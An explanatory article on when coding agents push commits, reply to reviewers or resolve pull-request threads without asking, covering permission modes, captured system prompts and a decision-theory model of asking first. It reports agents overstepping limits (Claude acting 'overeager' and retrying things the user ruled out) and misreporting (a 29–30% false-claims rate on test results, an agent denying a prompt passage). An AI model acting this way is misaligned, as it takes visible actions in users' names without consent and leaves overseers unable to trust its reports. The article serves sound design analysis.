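# Coding agents that push commits and post pull-request comments without asking

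## What a coding agent can do that other people see

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a web service, in a loop until it judges the task done. The tools that let it write and repair code also let it send that code to a shared server, propose merging it, reply to reviewers and close the issue that prompted the work. These actions are externally visible, meaning that someone other than the user can see their results, and they often appear under the user's name. Many of them change shared state, which is anything other people or systems also rely on, such as a branch on a server, an issue tracker or a running deployment.

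Problems arise when a request doesn't specify how far the agent may go. Suppose a colleague has left six comments on a developer's code, and the developer tells the agent to "address the comments". The agent could just edit the files, or it could also push the edits, reply to each comment, mark all six discussions as resolved and ask the colleague to review the code again. The agent usually has the technical ability to do all of this, but the request gives little evidence of what the user has authorized, either explicitly or by clear implication.

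### The agent loop

The model produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, supplies its standing instructions, runs the tool calls it writes and determines which of them need approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one such harness. If asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The harness adds each result to the model's context, and the model uses it in writing the next call.

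UT Austin's 2026 lecture *Coding agent fundamentals* divides each step of a coding agent's loop among three layers of software: the model chooses the next step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system or a remote service does the work. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and answers the user. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the call, so the harness is the natural place to stop an action. The user may see very little of this process. In the lecture's example, a two-sentence request to fix the handling of empty queries and run the checks starts six shell commands.

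A coding agent publishes changes the same way it displays them, by sending a line of text to the shell, so nothing in the loop marks when work leaves the machine. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the user could run in the terminal. For most developers, that includes commands that act on GitHub, the website where their team keeps its code.

A coding agent can act on GitHub with the user's permissions because GitHub's command-line client, `gh`, stores the user's login. After the user logs in once, `gh` keeps an authentication token in the system's credential store or, failing that, in a plain text file, and uses it for later commands. A user can also supply an older, "classic" token, which needs at least the scopes `repo`, `read:org` and `gist`, according to GitHub's *gh auth login*. These cover repositories, reading organization data, and gists (shared code snippets). GitHub's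 servers receive the same token whether a person or an agent runs the command, so an agent in a logged-in shell can comment, merge or delete wherever the token allows the user to.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session can access every repository that the connected GitHub account can see, including those where the user has not installed Claude's GitHub app. Running the agent in the cloud therefore does not by itself limit which repositories it can reach. To restrict the session's access, a team has to restrict the account on GitHub.

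### From working copy to deployment

Git is a program that records a project's history. A developer edits files in a working copy, which is an ordinary folder on their own machine. They then select the changes that belong together and save them as a commit, a snapshot with a message and an author. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, points out that a commit can exist on only one machine, and that this is often what a user wants while an agent is working.

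A branch is a named line of commits. Most teams keep the agreed version of their code on a branch called `main` and do new work on others. Pushing sends local commits to a remote copy of the repository that others can read. By default, `git push` updates the remote branch with the same name as the current one, according to the Git manual. An agent that runs it while on `main` therefore updates the remote `main` rather than a scratch branch.

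Git normally refuses a push that would discard commits on the remote copy. The `--force` option turns that check off, which can make the remote repository lose commits, according to Git's manual. The lost commits usually belong to a teammate who pushed in the meantime. Atlassian, a maker of development tools, notes that the loss is not always permanent, since the teammate may still have the work locally, and recommends `--force-with-lease`, which helps avoid overwriting other people's commits.

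A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, with a page for discussion. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and each comment can start a thread. Whoever opened the pull request, or anyone with write access to the repository, can mark a thread as resolved, which collapses it on the page. An agent with the author's credentials can therefore collapse a reviewer's objection without the reviewer's agreement. After making changes, the author can also ask the same reviewer to look again. GitHub's *Requesting a pull request review* describes this as a click beside the reviewer's name, and a review request sends a notification.

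Software also reacts to these events. Teams attach scripts called workflows to a repository to test the code or deploy it (install it where customers use it). In an example from GitHub's guide to deployments, a workflow runs whenever someone pushes to `main` or opens, reopens or updates a pull request aimed at `main`. According to an older edition of GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a workflow can also be set to start when someone creates, edits or deletes a comment on an issue or pull request, so even deleting a mistaken comment may start one.

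### Who is notified and what can be undone

According to GitHub's *About notifications*, GitHub subscribes people to a discussion when they open it, comment on it, close it or are mentioned in it, and a person who joins a repository watches all of its activity by default. According to an older list, GitHub's *Types of notifications*, GitHub also notifies a file's designated owners when someone opens a pull request that changes it. A reply in a busy repository therefore usually reaches more people than the two in the exchange, and the agent has no simple way to find out how many.

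| Action | Local or shared | Who is notified | What someone can undo | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Local | Nobody | Restore the file from a checkpoint or an earlier commit | The loss of contents that no checkpoint or commit holds |
| Commit | Local | Nobody | Amend or drop the commit before pushing | Very little while it stays on the machine |
| Push to own branch | Shared | Subscribers, if the branch has an open pull request | Push a commit that reverses it, or delete the branch | Copies that others have fetched |
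| Push to `main` | Shared | People who receive push emails or workflow results | Push a commit that reverses it | A deployment that has already run |
| Force-push | Shared | As for an ordinary push | Restore the old commits from a surviving copy | The loss of commits that no copy holds |
| Open a pull request | Shared | Watchers, requested reviewers, owners of the changed files | Close it, edit its text | Notices sent, workflows run |
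| Reply to a reviewer | Shared | Participants and watchers | Edit or delete the reply | Emailed copies, workflows run |
| Resolve a thread | Shared | Usually nobody | Reopen the thread | A merge by someone who missed the objection |
| Close an issue | Shared | Participants and watchers | Reopen the issue | Notices sent |
| Publish a gist | Shared | People whom the text mentions | Edit or delete the gist | Copies and forks by others |

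Even short replies call for caution, because everyone watching the pull request or the repository is notified of each comment. An agent that posts six replies one at a time sends every watcher six notifications. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* advises reviewers to collect their comments into a single review to limit notifications. If another agent, GitHub's Copilot, wrote the pull request, separate comments can also cause it to start working on the first one before the reviewer has finished writing the last.

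Other people can read gists, which are easily mistaken for private notes. A public gist is searchable, and its author cannot make it secret later. Anyone who finds the address of a secret gist can read it, as GitHub's *Creating gists* warns. Every gist is also a small repository that others can copy in full.

The visibility of an action does not determine whether it can be undone. A whole team can see when an agent closes the wrong issue, but one click reopens it. Deleting a local file that was never committed may be permanent, even though nobody else sees it happen. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Soldani notes that these checkpoints miss files changed only by shell commands and cannot recall a message or a pushed commit. A rule such as "ask before anything public" would let the agent delete the file without asking but make it ask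 before closing the issue.

Some actions fall between these extremes because someone can remove the record but not the effects. Comments are the most common example. The author can delete a comment within seconds, but by then notification emails containing its full text have gone out. Recipients can keep those emails for as long as their mail storage lasts, whereas the inbox on GitHub's website keeps unsaved notifications for up to five months, according to GitHub's *Configuring notifications*. The page also shows everyone who can read the repository that someone deleted a comment, according to GitHub's *Managing disruptive comments*. If someone edits the comment instead, the same readers can see the earlier wording in its edit history unless someone deletes it from there. People can edit the opening text of an issue or pull request but can't delete it.

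Reverting a commit also leaves the original visible, because it adds a second commit that cancels the first without removing it from the history. This is good enough for fixing a bug but doesn't hide a committed password. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* recommends revoking the password first because erasing it is so laborious. Even after someone rewrites the history and force-pushes it, the old commit remains in colleagues' clones, in forks, in cached pages on GitHub and in any pull request that refers to it. Anyone with an old clone can find the password by comparing the two histories, and a colleague who pulls into an old clone and then pushes will bring it back. The cleanup can also displace a teammate's work and detach review comments from the lines they were about, and it strips signatures from commits.

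If a push to `main` starts a deployment, reverting a faulty commit ten minutes later starts another, but customers have used the faulty version in between. If that version deleted database rows, reverting the code does not restore them.

Undoing an action that other people can see usually means taking another one. Reverting a commit that has been pushed takes a second push, which starts another round of checks, and reopening an issue sends another notification. An agent that cleans up its own mistake without asking may double the activity its user has to explain.

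### Whose name appears

When an agent works with the user's credentials, GitHub attributes its comments and pull requests to the user. Commits carry whatever author name the user has set in git, normally the user's own. Claude Code has standing instructions to add attribution lines to commits and pull requests, such as a "Co-Authored-By" line at the end of a commit message. The user can change or remove these lines in the settings, so a commit without them wasn't necessarily written by a person.

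Anthropic's cloud service has an auto-fix feature that watches a pull request, pushes repairs when a check fails or a reviewer comments, and may reply to the reviewer. These replies appear under the user's GitHub name, each labeled as coming from Claude Code. Human readers can see the label, but automated tools may well ignore it. Some teams use tools such as Atlantis, which change servers in response to a comment, and Anthropic advises them to consider leaving auto-fix off in any repository where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

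GitHub's Copilot cloud agent commits under its own name, with the developer who requested the work listed as co-author and a link to the session log in each commit message. According to GitHub, the agent's credentials let it push to only one branch, and it cannot run `git push` itself. It also cannot approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own drafts as ready for review. By default, workflows do not run until a person with write access has looked at the code and clicked a button. GitHub also prevents the developer who requested a pull request from approving it, so that a required review must come from someone else.

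When Copilot runs on a schedule or in response to an event, GitHub attributes its pull requests to whoever created the automation rather than to Copilot. The single-branch restriction and the hold on workflows limit the damage an agent can do, while a name on a commit only discloses who did the work. A team could impose comparable limits on an agent that commits under its user's name by giving it a token with fewer permissions.

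### The permission settings

Vendors publish rules on which of these actions an agent should confirm with its user, but the model may not follow them. The harness also checks each tool call against its own settings before running it. Claude Code's settings are typical enough to introduce the four basic arrangements.

In the strictest mode, which Claude Code calls Manual, the agent may read files freely, but most edits, shell commands and network requests bring up a permission prompt, where the user approves or refuses that one call. In a milder mode, Accept edits, the harness allows file edits and simple commands such as `mkdir` without asking, but still asks about other commands, including a push.

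Users who tire of the prompts can list commands that should run without approval, typically harmless ones like `git status` or `npm test`. They can also list commands that always need approval and commands that the harness always blocks. Claude Code checks the blocked commands first, then those that need approval, then the permitted ones, and applies the first match. So a block on all pushes stops a push to a scratch branch even if a narrower entry permits it. A mode for unattended scripts refuses everything outside the permitted list.

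With automatic review, a second model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode, Claude Code's form of automatic review, the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code starting with version 2.1.283. A developer who has changed no settings may therefore never see a prompt before a push.

The last arrangement has no checks except the user's explicit blocks and approval rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. Isolation protects the user's computer, but it doesn't protect a repository on GitHub if the session inside the container has network access and a token.

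All the lists match only the text of a command, so they can't account for its consequences. An entry for `git push *` covers both a push to a private experiment and a push that starts a deployment, but it misses a comment posted through `gh`. A team that cares about the difference can enforce limits on the server instead, where GitHub's branch protection can reject a force-push from anyone, even if the harness allowed it.

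## What developers' written rules tell agents to confirm

Unlike a list of permitted commands, a model that has read the project can often judge what a push will do. Developers of coding agents therefore also tell the model, in ordinary English, when to stop and ask. Much of this guidance is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model before the user's first message.

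Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat product but not those of Claude Code, as Willison complained in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Outsiders know the Claude Code prompts from captured copies. The software company Piebald extracts the texts from the compiled code of each release, and its *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) listed more than 500 in June 2026. Claude Code adds many of these texts only under particular settings, so a captured copy shows that Anthropic shipped a text, but not that every session used it.

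### "Executing actions with care"

The captured text most relevant to pushes and comments is headed "Executing actions with care". An annotated copy, *Executing Actions with Care*, and CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)* give the same wording. The agent is to consider how reversible an action is and how many people and systems, and how much data, a mistake would affect. It may take local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests, without asking. If an action is hard to reverse, affects shared systems or is otherwise risky, the agent should describe it to the user and ask first.

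An agent following the instruction has to ask if any one of these conditions is met, so it must ask before closing an issue and before deleting a local file. The stated reason is that a pause is a minor inconvenience, while lost work, an unintended message or a deleted branch can do a lot of harm.

The instruction then gives examples in four groups. The first is destructive actions, such as deleting branches and overwriting uncommitted changes. The second is actions that are hard to reverse, such as force-pushing and amending published commits. The third is actions that other people can see or that affect shared state, including pushing code, creating, closing or commenting on pull requests and issues, and sending messages by Slack or email. The fourth is uploads to outside web tools such as pastebins and gists, because search engines and caches may keep the content after the user deletes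 it. Anthropic seems to have added this group later, since *System Prompt*, a Chinese translation of the instruction from version 2.1.32, has only the first three.

When a user asks an agent to "address the comments", the instruction lets it edit the files and run the tests. The agent would have to ask before pushing or replying, because the instruction's examples include both. It would also have to ask before resolving a thread or requesting another review, which aren't in the examples but meet the general criterion because other people see them. An agent that read the instruction strictly would finish the edits and then ask about everything else, ideally in one message.

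A user can relax the default by explicitly asking the agent to work more autonomously. Otherwise, approving a push once does not approve pushes in other contexts, and an authorization covers only the scope the user specified. It isn't obvious what counts as another context. Suppose the user approves a push, an automatic check fails, and the agent has a fix to push to the same branch. The instruction requires the agent always to confirm unless a lasting instruction has authorized the action, which suggests that it should ask again. But Piebald also lists a short text named "Task approval continuity", which directs the agent to finish an agreed task without needless re-confirmation. If the agreed task was to get the checks passing, the second push looks like part of it.

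The instruction also tells the agent to look for the cause of a problem instead of bypassing a safety check, for example with `--no-verify`, a git option that skips a project's own tests before a commit. If the agent finds unfamiliar files or branches, it should investigate before deleting them because they may be the user's unfinished work. By the same reasoning, it should not force-push just because git has refused an ordinary push.

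Earlier rules were narrower but stricter about commits. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) records a rule that the agent must never commit unless the user explicitly asks. The agent could amend a commit only at the user's request or to include edits made by an automatic pre-commit script, and it first had to check who wrote the commit. The page's author thought these rules read like responses to real incidents. A commit is local and easy to undo, so the later test of reversibility and blast radius would by itself let the agent commit without asking.

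### The passage users found in July 2026

A second captured text instead discourages asking. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco described a week in which Claude Code kept setting off in directions Milco had not approved. When Milco asked why, the agent produced a paragraph from its own system prompt. According to that paragraph, the agent was operating autonomously, and the user was not watching and could not answer questions during the task. The paragraph continued: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The agent was to stop only for destructive actions or for real changes of scope that the user had to decide. It could offer further work afterwards but was not to ask permission beforehand.

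Milco then searched the installed program and found the paragraph in two places. The harness inserts it only under some conditions, which Milco could not identify. It was present on a personal machine set to Manual mode. On a work account the agent denied having it, and Milco guessed that Anthropic was withholding it from business customers or testing it on a fraction of users. This account of the agent's behavior comes from one person, but anyone with the same release could repeat the search. The text also predates the complaint, since Piebald's June list includes "Autonomous operation guidelines" and summarizes them in nearly the same terms.

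Milco objected most to the false statement that the user was absent. Another captured prompt, *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, avoids this problem by having the harness report whether the user's terminal window is in focus. The agent acts more freely if the user is away and more collaboratively if the user is watching. That prompt is still permissive in other ways, such as telling the agent to commit whenever it reaches a good stopping point.

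Anthropic has a reason to discourage questions. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that people dislike an agent that finishes two parts of a five-part job and then asks whether to continue. The user has already authorized the other three parts, so the question wastes time. Asking whether to post a reply under the user's name is different, because the user may never have considered posting one. The July passage discourages both questions unless the agent recognizes the reply as a change of scope.

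The two texts agree about most destructive actions. They differ over reversible actions that other people can see, because the July passage does not treat visibility as a reason to stop. The table applies each text to a request to address a reviewer's comments. Neither text mentions every action listed, so some entries are inferences from the general rule.

| Action | "Executing actions with care" | July 2026 passage |
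|---|---|---|
| Edit files, run tests | Proceed | Proceed |
| Push to the pull request's branch | Ask | Probably proceed, since a later commit can reverse it |
| Reply to the reviewer | Ask | Unclear, since the agent can delete the reply but not the emails |
| Resolve the threads | Ask | Probably proceed, since someone can reopen them |
| Request another review | Ask | Probably proceed |
| Close the related issue | Ask | Proceed if closing it follows from the request, otherwise stop |
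| Force-push over a teammate's commits | Ask | Stop |
| Delete a file that was never committed | Ask | Stop |

How an agent applies the July passage depends almost entirely on how it interprets "reversible". It will class a reply as reversible if it considers only the state of the repository, because the author can delete the reply, but not if it considers the people who have already read it by email. "Follow from the original request" is nearly as vague. A push arguably follows from "address the comments", because the reviewer can't see the changes without one. But that request doesn't settle who should resolve the threads, since teams differ on whether the author or the reviewer does it.

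The passage affects only whether the model itself asks. In Manual mode the harness still shows a permission prompt before a push, so Milco could have refused. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent can by default push to any branch of the repository it is working in without a prompt, and can create a pull request that matches what the user asked for.

### The current wording

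Which of the two texts a session gets now depends partly on the model. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. Wu told Willison that older models still receive the full prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), written by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, explains that strict rules were once needed to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, but that newer models can rely on judgment and context. Its examples of discarded rules concern code comments and planning documents. It doesn't mention the instruction on risky actions, which may have been kept, shortened or removed.

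Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, but this is weak evidence about pushes and comments. Wu said the team's main evaluations give the model a fully defined task and check that it fixes the bugs and passes the tests. An agent could score perfectly on such an evaluation and still post six replies that nobody wanted. The team is also building evaluations of behavior that annoys users, and Wu's example was an agent that asks too often.

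OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep system prompts lean. In guidance that Willison quotes, it reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests and cut the text the models processed by 41–66%. Developers who follow this advice will leave more decisions about visible actions to the model.

The published documentation for Claude Code is easier to check than the prompt, and its guidance on when to ask is closer to the July passage. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude should still ask when the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on Claude asking. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on August 14, 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The documentation's rules on the scope of approvals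 are closer to the older instruction. If the user approves a blocked action in conversation, the approval covers only that action unless the user makes it a standing permission. The user must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch to be force-pushed.

### Permission given in advance

The older instruction lets the agent skip asking each time only if a lasting instruction, such as one in a CLAUDE.md file, already gives permission. Claude Code loads this text file of project conventions at the start of each session. A developer could write in it that the agent may push to any branch except `main` once the tests pass, but must never reply to reviewers. The agent could then make those pushes without interrupting anyone.

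According to Anthropic's *Modifying system prompts*, a project's CLAUDE.md persists across sessions and the team shares it through git. This makes it convenient for setting a common policy, but the person who gave permission for a push may not be the person whose name appears on it. If one developer adds a line allowing the agent to comment on pull requests, a colleague's agent may comment under the colleague's name once the colleague pulls the change. A team that uses the file for permissions would benefit from reviewing changes to it as carefully as changes to its deployment scripts.

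Developers can also use this kind of file to withdraw permission. Milco added a section to a personal CLAUDE.md, which covers every project on the machine, telling the agent that the user was present, that the autonomy passage did not apply, and that it could not take an action just because the action was reversible. The section also required the agent to let the user make every technical decision that had more than one defensible answer. Most programming decisions do, so an agent that took this literally would ask a great many questions. A rule limited to pushes, comments and issues would have covered visible actions with far fewer questions.

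Claude Code now also saves memories automatically, and it isn't clear whether these count as lasting instructions. The memory prompt that CodeDocs Vault reproduces tells Claude to record both corrections and confirmations, including cases where the user accepts an unusual choice without objecting. If an agent pushes without asking and the user doesn't complain, it might record pushing as a preference. In a later session, it could treat that memory as standing permission the user never gave, even though the instruction on risky actions forbids generalizing from a single approval.

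Two shorter texts in Piebald's list define permission more narrowly. Claude Code's review command posts its findings as GitHub comments only if the user adds the `--comment` option, so the user decides whether to publish them when typing the command. When several agents work together, the harness adds a warning to the coordinating agent's messages that they are not user input or user confirmation. One agent therefore can't authorize another to push by saying that the user agreed.

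Anthropic recommends using settings, rather than an instruction in the conversation, for any limit that must hold. In auto mode, if a user writes "don't push", that limit stands until the user lifts it, and Claude may not lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But in a long session, the harness condenses older messages to save space, and the instruction may be lost. A settings rule that blocks pushes does not depend on the conversation, and a rule that requires approval for `git push` restores the prompt while the session stays in auto mode.

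### OpenAI's principle of controlled side effects

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit harm from a model's own errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to vague requests, where a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects.

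This principle leaves more to the model's judgment than Anthropic's list of examples does. When a user says "address the comments", it suggests that the agent should work out how to satisfy each comment but be careful about sending anything off the machine. It doesn't settle whether a push to the user's own branch is a side effect that needs approval or an ordinary part of the job.

OpenAI last announced changes to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions teenagers, false premises and honesty about capabilities, along with small edits, but nothing about side effects or autonomy. The principle has probably not changed much since 2025.

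According to nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026), the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discourages the agent from proposing a solution when it could make the change, and directs it to resolve difficulties itself. An early version of Claude Code's prompt allowed the agent to be proactive only once the user had asked for something, and told it not to surprise the user by taking actions without asking. If a user asked how to approach a problem, the agent was supposed to answer before acting. nilenso found the same general outlook in later versions, although Anthropic had moved the wording into the instructions for individual tools.

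The Codex passage is about changing code, so an agent can follow it fully and still stop before a push. The risk is that the agent treats publishing as one more step toward a finished result. If a reviewer is waiting for an answer, the agent could see this as a difficulty to resolve and post a reply because that is the quickest way to resolve it.

### Copilot's built-in limits

GitHub relies much less on the model's judgment for Copilot cloud agent. The agent can push to only one branch, so it doesn't have to decide whether a push to `main` is reversible. If someone mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch with a name beginning `copilot/`. The repository's branch protections and required checks also apply. GitHub signs Copilot's commits so readers can confirm where they came from and that nobody has altered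 them.

GitHub also restricts who can give the agent instructions. Only people with write access to the repository can start it, and it never receives comments from anyone else. When an automation starts the agent without a person's request, the automation's creator chooses which tools the agent may use. On a public project, where any stranger can comment, these limits matter as much as the limits on pushing because they prevent an outsider's comment from becoming the agent's next task.

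GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that the company requires approval before workflows run on Copilot's code because it treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Workflows may have access to passwords and tokens, so running unreviewed code could do damage beyond the branch. But waiting for approval delays the test results that the agent and its reviewers need to judge the work.

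Approval is still required by default, but since March 2026 repository administrators have been able to waive it so that workflows start as soon as Copilot pushes. The waiver is a form of advance authorization, like a line in CLAUDE.md, but only an administrator can grant it and it covers the whole repository. The single-branch limit still applies. In a repository where a push to any branch can start a deployment, the approval may have been a more important protection than that limit.

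These limits work whether or not the model understands the request, but they are coarse. Copilot can push to its branch at any time, even when the developer only wanted an opinion. The restrictions GitHub lists also do little to control what the agent writes in a discussion, since it can post a misleading reply to a reviewer without access to `main`. Its comments therefore depend on its instructions and judgment, even when its access is tightly restricted.

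### Rules and compliance

A rule in a prompt is good evidence of what a developer wants, but not of what the agent does. Developers sometimes add a rule because the agent has been misbehaving. CodeDocs Vault reproduces an instruction telling Claude to report failed tests honestly, which was active only for Anthropic staff. A programmer's note beside it in the code explains that one model version had a false-claims rate of 29–30%, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. The note doesn't record whether the instruction lowered the rate.

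In tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its later GPT-5 models had overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. The tests so far cover only text conversations, not agents, so the scores do not measure whether a model asks before it pushes commits.

Anthropic's engineers have described Claude as "overeager, taking initiative in a way the user didn't intend". Shihipar told Willison that Claude often tries even things he has ruled out in the conversation, and that auto mode then catches them.

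## When asking first is worth the interruption

The written rules on pushes and replies differ largely in how much weight they give to two harms, interrupting a user who would have said yes and doing something in public that the user did not want. Decision theory offers a way to compare them.

Suppose a developer has opened a pull request that makes a web service retry failed requests. Two reviewers have left seven comments. Three ask for clear fixes: a misspelled variable, a missing test and a file that the code never closes. One asks why the service waits 30 seconds before giving up. One disputes the design, arguing that the retries belong in a library the whole company uses. One concerns a function that a later commit removed. The last points out the same bug on a colleague's branch and asks for a fix there too. The developer tells the agent to "address the comments" and turns to other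 work.

### Five readings of the request

The agent can read the request in at least five ways, each adding a step to the one before.

| Reading | What the agent adds | What decides whether the user wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only | The three fixes, in local files | The request itself |
| Edit and commit | A local snapshot of the fixes | The developer's habits; little depends on it |
| Also push | New commits on the pull request | Team custom |
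| Also reply | Answers under the developer's name | The developer, who has to stand by them |
| Also resolve threads and request another review | A signal that the work is ready | Team custom, and the developer's own judgment |

The request plainly covers the three fixes. The best evidence that it also covers a push is GitHub's guide for pull-request authors, *Resolving reviews*, which says authors address most feedback by updating the code and pushing new commits. The guide also advises them to mark conversations as resolved as they go and to request another review after substantial changes. An agent that followed it exactly would arrive at the fifth reading. But the guide describes everything an author does to finish a review, and the developer may have meant to delegate only the programming.

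GitLab's *Improve 'Resolve Thread' Lifecycle for MR Comments* describes three customs among developers who use GitLab. Some authors resolve threads to track their remaining work, and some to tell the reviewer that a fix is in. Others think only the reviewer should resolve a thread, after checking the fix. *Simplify wording on the code review docs*, a proposed change to GitLab's own review guide, would have adopted this last rule, on the grounds that the reviewer should judge whether an author has "fully addressed" a comment. An agent may be able to learn which custom applies from the project's contribution guide or from earlier pull requests.

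Replies are harder to settle by custom because the agent is speaking for the developer. The agent could find a plausible reason for the 30-second wait in the code, but only the developer knows whether it was the real reason. In replying on the design dispute, the agent either gives in to the reviewer or refuses, and the developer has to live with the answer.

Developers who have written agent instructions for handling review comments have reached opposite conclusions about asking first. OpenAI's skill, as copied in Tessl's *gh-address-comments*, has the agent make fixes locally and draft a response where a comment needs an explanation. The agent may not reply, resolve threads or submit a review unless the user explicitly asks. The skill from AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, follows the fifth reading almost in full. According to skills.cat's *pr address*, the agent fixes, commits, pushes,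 replies and resolves, one comment at a time. This makes more sense for AutoGPT because some of its reviewers are bots that treat a thread as settled once the agent replies with a link to the fix.

### Implied authorization

American agency law has long dealt with instructions that leave out details. It defines an agent as a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces the rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law. The agent may do what the principal has stated or implied, as well as "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system.

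Under the Restatement, an agent given an unclear instruction should follow the principal's meaning if the agent knows it. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given everything the agent has noticed about the circumstances. So if the developer has said "address the comments" before and was annoyed to find the fixes unpushed, the agent has implied authorization to push when it gets that instruction again. Without that history, the team's custom is the next best guide.

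Vague instructions can give an agent more freedom than detailed ones. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives an example in which an employer tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer gives no other directions, and the assistant pays $150 for FedEx when UPS would have cost $100. The assistant probably has the authority to do so, because a reasonable person could believe the employer had consented.

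An agent may have authority to do something but not to cause all of its effects. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit checks, and the manager understands that the permission goes no further. One check, from a magazine, has a line printed on the back saying that endorsing it gives up all claims against the magazine. Open Casebook leaves the case as an exercise, but the manager almost certainly lacks authority to give up those claims, because the manager does not believe the photographer granted it. A coding agent faces the same problem when it has permission to push but the push would also start a deployment, or when replying "Done, thanks" in the design dispute would commit the developer to a rewrite.

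This is only an analogy, since *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* warns that software is not an agent in the legal sense. The incentives also differ. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a human agent who spends $50 more than authorized has to pay the $50. A coding agent has nothing to pay with, so the developer and the reviewers bear the consequences of its mistakes. That is a reason to read its implied authorization more narrowly than an employee's.

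### The ask-or-act rule

An agent that has a fair idea of what the user meant still has to decide whether to check. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats this as a comparison of expected utilities, in which the value of each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. The test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

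If the user wants the appointment, acting is best and doing nothing is worst. If the user doesn't want it, the order is reversed. Asking usually falls in between in both cases. The program therefore does nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below a lower threshold, acts when it is above an upper one, and asks when it is between the two. If an unwanted action would do more harm, the upper threshold rises.

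Four quantities are enough to decide whether a coding agent should ask before taking a single visible action. Let *p* be the probability that the user wanted the action, *L* the loss if they did not, *c* the loss from interrupting them to ask, and *q* the probability that the user, when asked, catches an unwanted action.

Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c*, plus (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*L* for the times when the user approves the unwanted action anyway. Asking is therefore the better choice when

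*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

The left side is the value of information, or how much the answer is expected to improve the outcome. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language-model agents. The agent considers the possible answers to a question, works out the best action after each, and asks only if the average improvement over acting now outweighs the burden of asking.

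Suppose the agent is deciding whether to ask before posting its replies. With illustrative figures of *p* = 0.9, *L* = 30 minutes, *c* = 1 minute and *q* = 1, the left side is 3 minutes, which is more than *c*, so the agent should ask. For a local edit that the developer could undo in a minute, *L* = 1 and the left side is only 0.1 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the developer approves most prompts without reading them and *q* falls to 0.2, the left side for the replies drops to 0.6 minutes, which is less than *c*, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

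That last result means that asking no longer protects the developer, not that posting the replies is safe. Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, is then worth reconsidering. The table shows how many minutes the developer can expect to lose with each option, assuming that the developer could post prepared replies in two minutes or make the edit in ten.

| Case (illustrative figures) | Act at once | Ask first | Leave it to the developer |
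|---|---|---|---|
| Post replies, *q* = 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Post replies, *q* = 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Local edit, *q* = 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

When the developer is unlikely to catch a mistake, the best option is for the agent to leave its drafts for the developer to post. How often developers catch mistakes when asked, *q*, has to be measured, but it depends partly on the question. A developer can check much more when shown the exact text of a reply than when asked "May I continue?"

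The rule also explains why an agent shouldn't ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 80%. At *p* = 0.9, such an agent would make the edit and post the replies, although a wrong reply does thirty times as much harm as a wrong edit. Dong and colleagues tested this in a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, their method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across all their tasks, which included recommending flights and shopping online, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

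*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. Asking often had no advantage when simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer. In a household planning task, the paper's method asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask, yet satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for that model. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked.

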